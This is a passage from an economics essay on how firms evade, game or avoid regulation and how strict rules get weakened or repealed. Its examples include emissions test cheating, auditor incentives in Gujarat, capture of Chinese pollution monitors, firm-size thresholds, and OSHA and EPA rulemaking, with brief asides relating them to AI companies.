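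Both markets had a predictable laboratory test and little checking on the road. If a regulator keeps the limit but sometimes tests ordinary cars in traffic, this kind of software becomes much riskier to use.

The American limit almost certainly did not backfire across all cars. Volkswagen's diesels made up less than one percent of new cars sold in the United States in those years. If one car in a hundred emitted 20 times the limit and all the others emitted exactly the limit, total emissions would be 19 percent higher than with full compliance. Doubling the limit would have raised them by 100 percent if every car emitted as much as it was allowed to.

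### How European carmakers passed their fuel tests

Cheating can also spread through a whole industry. The European Union announced Europe's first binding limit on carbon dioxide from cars in 2007, passed it into law in 2009 and phased it in between 2012 and 2015. No carmaker met the limit in 2007. If carmakers had left their ranges unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of 1,250 euros per car. Several countries also began to tax cars according to their official emissions.

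Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used records from a Dutch fuel-card company to find out whether cars had really improved. The records covered more than 250,000 drivers and 66 million visits to filling stations between 2004 and 2015. Drivers entered their mileage whenever they bought fuel, so the records showed how much fuel each car actually used. Because carbon dioxide emissions depend directly on the fuel a car burns, the researchers could compare real use with the laboratory ratings.

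For cars made before 2007, the gap between fuel consumption on the road and in the laboratory was small and fairly stable. It then grew quickly, averaging more than 50 percent for 2014 models. The pattern was similar for all carmakers. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65 percent of the improvement recorded in laboratories after the policy began was false.

Most of the methods needed no secret software. Carmakers paid the companies that ran the tests, and the rules did not expressly forbid modifying the test car. Carmakers could remove mirrors and roof racks, tape over the gaps between body panels, take out optional equipment and over-inflate the tyres. Much of this was therefore avoidance rather than evasion, although the effect on the official figures was the same as if carmakers had made them up. American rules were much more specific about the condition of the test car.

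The weak laboratory test let carmakers game their results, and the timing suggests that the carbon rules gave them more reason to do so. Europe had used the same test for about a decade before those rules, for consumer labels and for limits on other pollutants. Carmakers could have exploited its weaknesses throughout, but the gap widened only once the carbon rating affected fines and taxes. In a simulation of the car market, Reynaert and Sallee found that the policy roughly tripled what a single carmaker could gain by gaming the test when its competitors were honest.

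It is harder to say how much the rule's strictness mattered, because Europe went from no carbon limit to a demanding one, with no milder limit for comparison. The remaining 35 percent of the improvement was real, and a separate study by Reynaert also found that carmakers had adopted cleaner technology as well as gaming the test. This suggests that the rule did not backfire compared with having no rule, unless buyers who overestimated their savings bought many more cars, a possibility Reynaert and Sallee mention.

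They also found that gaming probably benefited car buyers, even the ones it misled. It was a cheap way to meet the rule, and competition led firms to pass on some of the savings through lower prices. This may help explain why false results can last for years, since the seller and the buyer both gain and the people harmed by the pollution are not part of the sale. In 2017 Europe began to replace the old laboratory test and to add road tests for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides.

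### Changing who pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether better auditing could reduce false reports without changing the pollution limits. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which oversaw about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, the most polluting plants had needed a yearly report from a private auditor, whom they chose and paid. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. AI companies face a similar conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own models.

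The system already had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify those who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, usually less than it would have cost to take all the measurements, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

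The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, which was enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
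- In the second year, they told auditors that their pay would depend on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than an implausibly clean result. The reforms reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked for plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors.

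A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution had also dropped at the plants with reformed audits, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. This is a modest change across the group, relative to how widely readings vary. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

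This is stronger evidence about stringency than the Chinese satellite study because it was a randomised experiment and independent engineers took their own measurements. Both groups faced the same limits, so the experiment shows that honesty can improve a great deal without making a rule milder. It does not show how either group would have reacted to a stricter limit. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment also does not show which mattered most, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped.

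More recent evidence from China supports the same conclusion. *Monitoring by Monitoring* (2026) examines a programme of independent checks on Chinese firms' chimney monitors. When the checks began, manipulation fell and reported emissions rose, which suggests that firms had been underreporting. Pollution then declined, and the surrounding air became measurably cleaner. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes a project that is studying a device that detects tampering. Its randomised roll-out should allow a firmer test.

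India has since adopted part of the Gujarat design nationally. Its 2025 audit rules assign registered auditors to firms at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). The Gujarat study tested all four changes together, so its results do not show how much random assignment will achieve without the other three.

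### Winning over an independent monitor

Air monitoring in Chinese cities also lacked independence, because city leaders' careers depended partly on air quality and their own staff reported the figures. According to the American Economic Association's summary of a 2022 study by Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, reported levels of particle pollution jumped by roughly a third after the central government introduced automatic monitoring stations. Officials had probably been understating the problem, since the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

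Cities then found ways to influence the automatic stations' readings. Workers sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into them. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private companies. It chose and paid the companies itself, and it gave each one cities in several provinces so that none would grow too close to local officials.

In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found that cities got around the reform by buying other things from the companies that monitored them. The chance that a city had given a contract to the company that would later monitor it was 12.5 percent before the reform and rose by 16.6 percentage points afterwards. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After such a contract, the monitoring stations reported cleaner air, but satellites detected no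 change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that these deals cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's improvement in the cities that made them.

Officials in those cities also took fewer enforcement actions for air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station. False readings had reduced the pressure to enforce the rules. Counting only the pollution that a firm or a city conceals can miss this harm.

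The central government paid the Chinese companies for monitoring, much as a central fund paid the auditors in Gujarat. But the Chinese companies could still earn money from the cities they monitored. The Gujarat auditors also knew that an engineer might repeat any of their readings and that they would be paid less if the results differed. A regulator that copies only the central payment lacks this check, which would expose a side deal.

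Satellites can provide such a check, and they have improved since the study of coal plants. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured pollution from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis, in two-week averages over a year. The researchers calibrated their method against chimney monitors at American power plants. Estimated emissions rose as the site added turbine capacity, but with a delay, which suggests that the operator ran only some of the turbines at first. The site suited the method because it was a large source and the nearest power plant emitted very little. In a crowded industrial area, a regulator would still need someone to visit and measure each chimney.

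## When do firms redesign their products or move their activity to escape a rule?

Every rule has to define what it covers, and firms can legally avoid it by changing their business to fall outside the definition. They may stay below a size threshold, fit a product into a category with looser requirements, keep old equipment that the rule exempts, or move the activity elsewhere. Because avoidance is legal, it doesn't carry the risk of punishment that falsifying results does.

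### Staying below a threshold

In France, many labour laws apply once a firm reaches 50 employees. In the 1990s and 2000s, a firm of that size had to set up a health and safety committee and a works council, an elected body that represents employees. It also had to share profits with its staff and faced greater liability for workplace accidents.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to look for firms that stayed small to avoid these duties. They found far more manufacturers with 49 employees than with 50. Economists call this clustering on the favourable side of a threshold "bunching". Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size. About 12 percent of them had exactly 49 the next year, while 4 percent of firms with 47 employees and 2 percent of those with 52 had the same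 number a year later.

To measure bunching, researchers have to estimate how many firms of each size would exist without the boundary. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, which means that the number of firms falls by the same proportion each time size doubles. Among French manufacturers, there were about 3.5 times as many firms of any given size as of twice that size. This pattern is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and Garicano and colleagues compared that line with the actual counts. They found more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer between 50 and 58. Above that, the counts followed a parallel but lower line, which suggests that the laws made each worker more expensive and so led larger firms to hire fewer people. The researchers estimate that the laws cost these firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on wages.

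They did not measure how much protection workers lost, but their output figures allow a rough estimate. Firms with about 49 to 58 employees produced about 3.5 percent of output, and larger firms produced about 72 percent. Even if every firm in that range was avoiding the laws, less than 5 percent of the output the laws were meant to cover would have escaped.

Estimates of the economic cost vary much more. Garicano and colleagues put it at 3.4 percent of national income, largely because they assume that French wages cannot fall enough to prevent unemployment. Gourio and Roys studied the same threshold in *Size-dependent regulations* (2014) and found that removing it would raise output per worker by just under 0.3 percent.

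Much of the bunching at 49 employees may come from firms under-reporting their size. Firms state their own size on their tax returns, but the number rarely affects their tax bill, so the tax authorities generally do not check it. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, instead counted employees from social security records, which list every job, and the peak at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than the records showed rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent near the threshold.

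Declaring a smaller size seems to have helped firms escape the law. The share of firms with a works council, or at least an election for one, jumped from about 25 to 60 percent at 50 declared employees, but did not jump at 50 actual employees. Among firms with the equivalent of about 70 full-time employees, more than half had reported no election. Much of what looked like avoidance was therefore evasion, and far more workers went without a works council than one would estimate from the number of firms at 49 employees.

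### Fitting a product into a looser category

Many governments set looser fuel-economy standards for larger or heavier cars, because it usually costs more to make a large car meet the same target as a small one. This gives carmakers a reason to build bigger cars. Chip designers have also adapted their products to fit US export limits.

In Japan, each car's fuel-economy target fell in steps as its weight rose. Under the older of two recent standards, the target dropped from 13 kilometres per litre to 10.5 at 1,520 kilograms. Each company had to meet the average of its cars' targets, so adding a little weight to a model just below a step made the whole fleet's target easier to reach.

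Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined every car model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of models at each weight, leaving out the weights where the target dropped, and then compared the number of models at those weights with the curve. Japan had 3.75 times as many models at 1,520 kilograms as the curve predicted, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kilograms. When the government introduced a new standard with steps at different weights, the peaks moved to the new steps, so buyers' tastes are an unlikely explanation. Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10 percent of models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms.

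Under the new standard, the targets for very small cars, known in Japan as kei-cars, hardly varied with weight. When the government offered a subsidy for models that beat their targets, carmakers generally made the qualifying kei-cars more efficient and slightly lighter, while they made most of the larger qualifying cars more efficient and heavier.

The study does not report what share of the intended fuel saving was lost, but it can be estimated roughly. Under the new standard, crossing a step typically allowed a car to burn about 9 percent more fuel. If one car in ten crossed a step, the fleet could burn about 0.9 percent more. In Ito and Sallee's simulation of the new targets, fuel consumption fell by about 10 percent, so the added weight would have cancelled roughly a tenth of the saving. This estimate assumes that every model sells equally well, but the loss would have to be many times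 larger for the rule to increase fuel use overall.

The extra weight also made the cars more dangerous to other people on the road, which fuel figures don't measure. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that it causes 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of the cars sold in a single year. A full assessment of the rule would have to weigh these deaths against the benefits of burning less fuel.

Ito and Sallee also simulated three rules that would achieve the same average improvement in fuel consumption.

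| Rule | Average cost per car | Average change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Targets based on weight, which every car must meet | $1,843 | +33 kg |
| One target for all cars, which every car must meet | $3,590 | None |
| One target for all cars, with trading | $731 | None |

A single target without trading is expensive because some cars already meet it while others need drastic changes. With trading, a company whose cars beat the target can sell credits to one whose cars miss it, so the improvements happen where they are cheapest. The dollar amounts are uncertain and roughly double under different assumptions, but the order of the three rules stays the same. The gap between the weight-based rule and the trading rule is smaller in the study's published version, where the weight-based rule costs twice as much as the trading rule, according to *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase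 size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018).

### Keeping old equipment

Governments often apply strict rules only to new equipment, since changing a design is easier than rebuilding machines already in use. In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht pointed out that this can keep old cars on the road longer. If a stricter emissions standard makes new cars more expensive, some buyers will look for used ones instead. Used cars then become more valuable, so owners repair cars they would otherwise have scrapped. Older cars are usually dirtier, so this offsets some of the benefit of the standard.

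In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem used American registration and price data to measure how strongly scrapping responds to the value of used cars. Scrapping also affects prices, so a simple comparison of the two would be misleading. They instead used changes in petrol prices, which shift the value of efficient used cars relative to inefficient ones. They found that a 1 percent rise in a car's value reduces the scrap rate by about 0.7 percent. For example, about 10.3 percent of 15-year-old cars are scrapped each year. If those cars became 10 percent more valuable, the figure would fall to about 9.6 percent.

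In Jacobsen and van Benthem's model of the American car market, 13 to 16 percent of the fuel savings expected from fuel-economy standards disappear because people keep older, less efficient cars. Whether standards increase the total number of cars on the road can't be settled from the study. Jacobsen and van Benthem later explained in a comment on a proposed American rule that this also depends on how many people switch to other forms of transport when cars become more expensive.

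A loss of 13 to 16 percent makes a standard less effective but falls far short of making it backfire. American limits on exhaust pollution, which are separate from fuel-economy standards, have been very successful despite the same problem. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, report that air pollution per mile from new vehicles has fallen by more than 99 percent since the limits began in the 1960s. They compare vehicles that faced different limits at different times and attribute between half and all of this fall to the limits.

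Most of the remaining pollution comes from vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old. American registration fees and vehicle taxes make this worse because they are higher for newer, cleaner vehicles. Jacobsen and colleagues simulated basing the fees on the pollution expected from each type and age of vehicle. The benefits came to about $300 billion, mostly because owners scrapped old, dirty vehicles sooner. Introducing the exhaust limits of the 2000s a year earlier would have brought benefits of $20 billion to $30 billion. But higher fees on old vehicles would fall heavily on poorer households, which are more likely to own them.

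Stricter rules for new equipment are more likely to backfire as new equipment becomes cleaner. Suppose an old machine emits 100 units of pollution a year and a new one emits 10. Compared with the old rule, lowering the limit for new machines to 5 cuts pollution by 5 units for each replacement that goes ahead and adds 90 for each one that an owner postpones. If more than one owner in 19 postpones, pollution rises that year. The increase may be temporary, since old machines eventually wear out.

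Owners of power plants in the United States face a similar choice. Under a programme called New Source Review, new plants must install modern pollution controls, but existing plants are exempt until they undergo a major modification. An owner might therefore put off improvements to keep the exemption. In 2012 the economists James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram reported some evidence that the programme had reduced investment at exempt coal plants, but they found no clear effect on emissions.

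### Moving the activity

Firms can also move production to a place with milder rules. The American Clean Air Act is a good test of how much they do this, because counties with poor air quality had to impose tougher rules, and some companies faced much heavier regulation than others because of where their factories were. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used these differences to study American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. The regulation caused the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent. For a company with a third as many assets abroad as at home, that increase would equal less than 2 percent of its domestic assets. The figure does not measure how much pollution moved, because a foreign factory may be cleaner or dirtier than the one it replaces.

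Moving within the United States appears to have been more common. Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson found that the tougher county rules reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26 to 45 percent. Some of the missing plants probably opened in other counties, while others may never have opened. The Act exempts small firms, but Becker and Henderson found no evidence that firms stayed small to qualify.

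Virtually none of the many earlier international studies reviewed by Dean in 1992 and Zarsky in 1999 found a significant link between weak environmental standards and where multinationals chose to operate. This may be partly because the studies compared industries. Ederington, Levinson and Minier suggested in 2005 that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs also tend to be the hardest to move, so comparing industries could miss firms that do relocate. Hanna avoided this problem by comparing companies according to the regulation they faced, but still found only a modest effect.

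Where the activity goes can matter as much as how much of it moves. Smog does less damage in a thinly populated area than in a crowded city, so moving the activity out of a city could reduce the total harm even if emissions stayed the same. But carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so every tonne that moves abroad cancels a tonne saved at home.

Lending is easier to move than a factory, and it can escape a rule without leaving the country. Shadow banks lend without taking deposits, so many bank rules don't apply to them. Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru found in 2018 that shadow banks' share of new American home loans had nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Banks had pulled back most in areas where they faced tighter regulatory constraints, and shadow banks had partly filled the gap. Using a model, the researchers estimated that regulation accounted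 for about 60 percent of shadow banks' growth and better technology for about 30 percent. This doesn't show that the financial system became less safe, since a lender without insured deposits poses different risks from a bank. AI companies may also be able to avoid a rule without moving abroad, for example by using a model only internally when the rule covers released products.

### When to soften the rule and when to move the boundary

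Firms are most likely to avoid a rule when a small, cheap change takes them across a sharp boundary and saves them a lot of money. Adding weight to a Japanese car was such a change. Moving a steelworks abroad might save money on pollution controls, but the move would be very expensive.

A regulator can reduce avoidance by making a rule less strict, which lowers the reward for escaping it, or by changing the rule's boundary so that escaping is harder. Suppose a strict rule costs each firm 100 and provides 10 units of safety, while a milder one costs 50 and provides 7. Firms can avoid either rule at a cost spread evenly from 0 to 200 across firms, and firms that avoid a rule provide no safety. The strict rule backfires slightly, because half of the firms avoid it and average safety is 5, whereas only a quarter avoid the milder rule and average safety is 5.25.

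Now suppose the regulator redraws the boundary so that avoidance costs every firm twice as much. Only a quarter of firms then avoid the strict rule, and average safety rises to 7.5. Under the milder rule, it rises only to about 6.1. In this example, softening the rule alone gains 0.25 units of safety, while keeping it strict and moving the boundary gains 2.5.

The right way to redraw a rule's boundary depends on how firms get around it. A single fuel-economy target with trading gives carmakers no reason to add weight. Pollution fees on old cars extend the policy to those cars. A standard for all cars sold in a country, including imports, stops a carmaker from escaping it by moving production abroad.

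Replacing steps with a smooth slope only partly solves the problem. Since 2012, American fuel-economy targets have fallen gradually as the area between a car's wheels increases. This removes the reason to stop at a particular size, but every increase in size still lowers the target. Ito and Sallee point out that American and Japanese regulators based their targets on the relationship between size and fuel economy in existing cars. This approach would be ideal only if carmakers never changed a car's size in response to the targets. Since they do, a flatter slope would work better.

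Boundaries often exist for good reasons, such as sparing small firms from duties that would be especially expensive for them. A government may also have no power over the place where an activity has moved. In either case, a milder rule may be better, but the regulator first needs to know whether firms are legally avoiding the existing rule or breaking it. In 2019 France softened how its size thresholds apply, and supporters of the change cited research such as that of Garicano and colleagues. But if Askenazy and colleagues are right that many firms were under-reporting their size, France could have protected more workers by checking the declared numbers against its social security records.

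## When do strict rules get delayed, weakened or repealed?

Firms that cannot cheaply escape a rule can try to remove it through the courts or the legislature. An agency that expects a long fight over every strict rule may write fewer rules in the first place.

In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), John Mendeloff argued that this had probably happened with toxic substances in the United States. The main example was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which limits workers' exposure to dangerous chemicals. Mendeloff thought OSHA's standards were often too strict, and that this was partly why there were too few of them. *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988) made the case at book length.

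### How strict standards could lead to fewer standards

By 1981 OSHA had regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single rule that set no exposure limits. A government research institute had recommended more than 30 other new or tighter limits that OSHA had not yet addressed. Mendeloff thought strictness had contributed to this backlog in several ways:

- Strict rules need more proof. OSHA usually sought the strictest standard that would survive in court, and it had to justify that standard to judges and, from the mid-1970s, to White House reviewers. This took more time and staff than defending a plainly reasonable limit.
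- Strict rules attract more lawsuits. According to Mendeloff, the only major OSHA rule that industry did not challenge was the one for acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics. That rule did not push the limit as low as technology allowed.
- Strict rules use up political tolerance. Mendeloff suggested that many people would accept spending $1 billion a year to prevent 100 fatal cancers but would balk at spending $100 billion to prevent 10,000, although the cost per cancer is the same.

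Some of OSHA's standards were very expensive for the number of lives they saved. Mendeloff cited these estimates by John Morrall and Ivy Broder:

| Standard | Average cost per cancer death averted |
|---|---|
| Arsenic | $20.2 million |
| Benzene | $18.9 million |
| Coke-oven emissions | $4.5 million |
| Acrylonitrile | $3.5 million |
| Asbestos | Under $200,000 |

Asbestos accounted for almost 90 percent of the deaths that these five standards would avert. The estimates are uncertain. *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation* (Viscusi 1986) put the cost of the arsenic standard at almost $70 million per life saved. Averages also understate the cost of the final reductions in exposure. The acrylonitrile standard cut exposure from 20 parts per million to 2, and Mendeloff thought going from 3 to 2 probably cost at least twice the average for each death averted.

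Mendeloff therefore suggested that five standards a year, each cutting exposure by 50 percent, would probably be more cost-effective than one standard a year cutting it by 95 percent. If there are 20 hazards, each killing 100 people a year, and deaths fall in proportion to exposure, the milder approach saves 250 lives in the first year and the stricter one saves 95. After four years the milder approach has covered every hazard and saves 1,000 lives a year. The stricter approach passes that rate in year 11, and by year 19 it has saved more lives in total.

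Unions and environmental groups could reasonably prefer the stricter approach on those figures. Mendeloff anticipated this view and answered that its supporters seem to assume that new hazards eventually stop appearing. If they keep coming, the stricter agency may never catch up. But the milder approach also depends on the assumption that softer standards are much quicker to issue. In this example, the milder agency has to issue nearly two standards for each strict one just to keep pace in the first year.

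Mendeloff called the conceptual argument strong but acknowledged "a much weaker empirical case" for the claim that strictness had deprived the country of substantial health benefits.

### OSHA's record

OSHA issued more health standards in the 1970s as its standards became stricter, which is not what Mendeloff's argument predicts. According to *Liberalism at Work*, a history of the agency, OSHA issued four new permanent health standards between 1971 and 1976, when it generally deferred to employers and often gave great weight to costs. In 1978 alone it issued six, and it set four of those at the lowest feasible level of exposure.

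The main change was political. President Carter took office in 1977 and appointed Eula Bingham, a public health professor, to run OSHA. Bingham reports in *Workplace Regulation Gone Wrong* that the agency issued 10 of its first 14 health standards between 1977 and 1981, and only six new or updated ones in the next seven years. The Center for Public Integrity's *Unequal Risk* (2015) says the momentum ended when Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election and replaced Bingham with a construction executive.

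With the same political support, OSHA under Bingham might have issued even more standards if they had been milder. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's strict limit on benzene because the agency had not shown that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. OSHA took nearly seven years to issue a new limit.

Shapiro and McGarity, in *Reorienting OSHA* (1989), found that OSHA's first 12 health standards took an average of four years and two months to adopt, and that court cases delayed them by another two years. But they blame much of the delay on problems that a milder limit would not have solved: OSHA had too few scientists, its departments could not set deadlines for one another, and it had to let interested parties cross-examine witnesses.

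OSHA also had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before it could act, so employers saved money for as long as the process lasted. A drug company, by contrast, cannot sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, so it has a reason to supply evidence and help the regulator finish its review, even if the safety test is demanding.

Shapiro and McGarity report that businesses challenged all but four of OSHA's first 18 health standards. With so few unchallenged standards for comparison, the lawsuits do not show whether milder standards would have escaped challenge. Even the acrylonitrile standard, which Mendeloff cites as an example of restraint, cut permitted exposure by 90 percent.

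### A law too strict to apply

The experience of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is better evidence for Mendeloff's argument. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and limit them with "an ample margin of safety", and did not mention costs. The EPA believed there might be no safe level of a substance that causes cancer, so the law, read literally, could require zero emissions.

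A zero limit on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, could have closed the industry. Mendeloff quotes David Doniger, who observed that the EPA wanted neither to flout the law nor to close the industry, so it put off a standard for almost three years after the gas was found to cause cancer in people. OSHA, whose law allowed it to consider feasibility, issued a strict workplace limit for the gas in 1974.

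The EPA's 1976 standard required the best available technology instead of zero emissions. According to Graham's *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985), the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued because it thought the standard too lenient. In a settlement, the EPA apparently agreed to tighten the standard and accept zero emissions as a goal, but by 1985 it still had not done so.

Deadlines made the EPA more cautious about starting to regulate a pollutant. Once it listed one, it had 180 days to propose a standard and another 180 to finish it, and citizens could sue if it was late. The agency could avoid these duties by not listing the pollutant. Graham blames the combination of tight deadlines and very stringent rules for much of the EPA's delay, although lawsuits also forced it to finish some standards.

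Under Carter, the EPA listed three pollutants, proposed standards for one and completed none. OSHA was at its most productive in the same four years, so an unsympathetic White House cannot explain the EPA's inactivity. The EPA had other priorities, and a 1977 congressional report criticised it for concentrating on more common pollutants. The Reagan administration was hostile, and under its first EPA head, from 1981 to early 1983, the agency listed no pollutants and proposed no standards under section 112.

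By 1990 the EPA had completed standards for only seven pollutants. Congress then rewrote the section to list 189 pollutants itself, set a timetable, and tell the EPA to begin with standards based on the best controls each industry had already demonstrated. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that the EPA has since issued standards for more than 230 categories of polluter, such as refineries and steel mills.

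The two totals measure different things, because the old law regulated one pollutant at a time and the new one regulates industries. Congress also changed the list, the timetable and the test of strictness together, so the more practical test may explain only part of the difference. The new law kept a demanding health test but moved it to a later stage, so it no longer held up the first round of cuts. According to the EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*, the agency must decide eight years after the first controls whether the remaining risk calls for more.

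### The seat belt interlock, 1974

The seat belt interlock placed little burden on carmakers. NHTSA had wanted air bags or other automatic protection, and adopted the interlock as a stopgap when those fell behind schedule. Carmakers that could choose between automatic restraints and interlocks chose interlocks, according to the LSU Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001).

NHTSA had some warning that drivers would resist seat belt interlocks. The Transportation Research Board found only one study of interlocks that the agency had funded before requiring them. In that study, drivers of rental cars with an interlock wore belts on 56 percent of trips, compared with about 50 percent for those with only a reminder, a difference that was not statistically significant. About a third of each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

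Many owners disabled their seat belt interlocks. A later survey reported by Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, found belt use of 29.2 percent in 1974 cars, which had the interlock, and 21.1 percent in 1976 models, which did not. The gap was much smaller than in the first street counts.

The interlock requirement seems to have been repealed mainly because it annoyed users and was introduced in a rush. A Republican administration introduced the requirement and a Republican president signed the ban, so a change of government does not explain the repeal. The car industry may have contributed. Mother Jones (1977), a campaigning magazine, reported that some congressional staff believed Ford Motor Company had written the amendment, but this is hearsay. In a national survey in 1978, people preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over interlocks or laws that made them wear belts. They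 seem to have objected more to a device that controlled drivers than to strict demands on carmakers.

The backlash affected more than the interlock, because the 1974 law also let Congress veto later rules on automatic restraints. Yet in 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole adopted a more ambitious policy, ordering carmakers to phase in automatic protection from the 1987 model year. The government might drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws by April 1989.

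Carmakers responded by campaigning heavily for belt laws. The states missed the target, so the automatic protection requirement stayed and eventually led to air bags in every new car. By 1992, belt laws, which most people had opposed in 1978, also covered 93 percent of Americans.

The interlock later returned in a milder form. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a General Motors system, offered on some 2015 fleet cars, that lets the engine start but keeps the driver from shifting into gear for up to 30 seconds if someone in front is unbelted.

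### California's zero-emission mandate, 1990

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board required that 2 percent of the cars the largest carmakers sold in the state be emission-free in 1998, rising to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. The industry could not meet these targets with the batteries it had, so this was a technology-forcing standard, meaning one that requires better technology than firms have when regulators adopt it.

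In 1995 an expert panel told the board that batteries good enough for a mass-market car would not be ready by 1998. The following March, the board dropped its targets for the years before 2003. In return, carmakers promised to put a few thousand battery cars on the road as a demonstration and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide earlier than federal law required.

The board then allowed companies to meet much of the 2003 target with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and several dealers sued, and in June 2002 a federal judge temporarily blocked the rule. The judge objected that the credits for hybrids depended partly on fuel economy, which federal law allows only the national government to regulate. The board had added those credits to make the mandate easier to meet, so softening the rule created a new legal weakness. The board rewrote the mandate again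 in 2003.

The combination of a strict target and an early date was much of the reason the board retreated. Carmakers and oil companies campaigned hard against the mandate, but the battery panel gave the board a reason to retreat even without that pressure. User annoyance mattered little, because the rule did not require anyone to buy an electric car.

California's zero-emission vehicle mandate survived in a different form after a long delay. By 2023, about a quarter of new cars sold in the state were zero-emission. Subsidies, cheaper batteries and Tesla's success also contributed, though Tesla itself earned money by selling mandate credits to other carmakers. A requirement for cleaner petrol cars alone would have been easier to meet in 1998 and would have given companies less reason to develop electric ones.

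The latest version of California's rule was meant to end sales of new conventional petrol cars by 2035, which required federal permission. The Biden administration granted permission in December 2024, but in June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution of Congress revoking it. The rollback came from outside the state and did not depend on a finding that the technology had failed.

### The ergonomics rule, 2001

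OSHA's ergonomics rule lasted only two months after taking effect, and employers never had to comply with its main provisions. It addressed injuries from heavy lifting, awkward postures and repeated movements. OSHA issued the rule in November 2000, during the disputed election in which President Clinton's party lost the White House. It took effect on 16 January 2001, four days before George W. Bush became president.

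Congress repealed the ergonomics rule in its first successful use of the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets a simple majority cancel a recent rule if the president agrees. The Senate voted 56 to 44 against the rule on 6 March, the House followed the next day, and Bush signed the resolution on 20 March.

The change of government was the immediate cause of the repeal, since Clinton would almost certainly have vetoed the resolution. If OSHA had finished the rule a year earlier, Congress could not have used this shortcut against it. But the rule's design also made it easy to attack. It covered about 100 million workers in almost every industry, and when injured workers could not do their jobs, it required employers to keep paying most of their wages for up to 90 days. Business groups said that this interfered with state workers' compensation systems.

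The rule's breadth may also have contributed to its fatal timing. Bingham had observed years earlier that a rule aimed at a few plants can move quickly, but one covering many industries becomes so complicated that it may stall. The government announced in 1990 that it intended to regulate ergonomics, and opponents in Congress used budget bills to hold OSHA back for part of the following decade. They did this before the final rule existed, so its exact terms cannot have been their only objection.

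California's milder ergonomics standard, in force since 1997, generally requires nothing until two workers doing the same job have suffered diagnosed injuries within a year. Trucking associations sued to overturn the standard, but it survived. Washington State adopted a broader rule in 2000, and voters repealed it in 2003. These few, roughly comparable cases fit the idea that milder rules last longer, but they do not show that California's rule prevented many injuries.

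Federal OSHA kept its general power to act against serious recognised hazards, and it published voluntary guidelines for industries such as nursing homes and poultry processing. The Congressional Review Act bars an agency from reissuing a repealed rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law. The ergonomics rule is the most likely of the three to have backfired, because its repeal left no binding federal standard and made it riskier to try again. But it backfired only if a milder rule would have survived, and the opposition in the 1990s makes that uncertain.

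### Would industry fight a milder rule just as hard?

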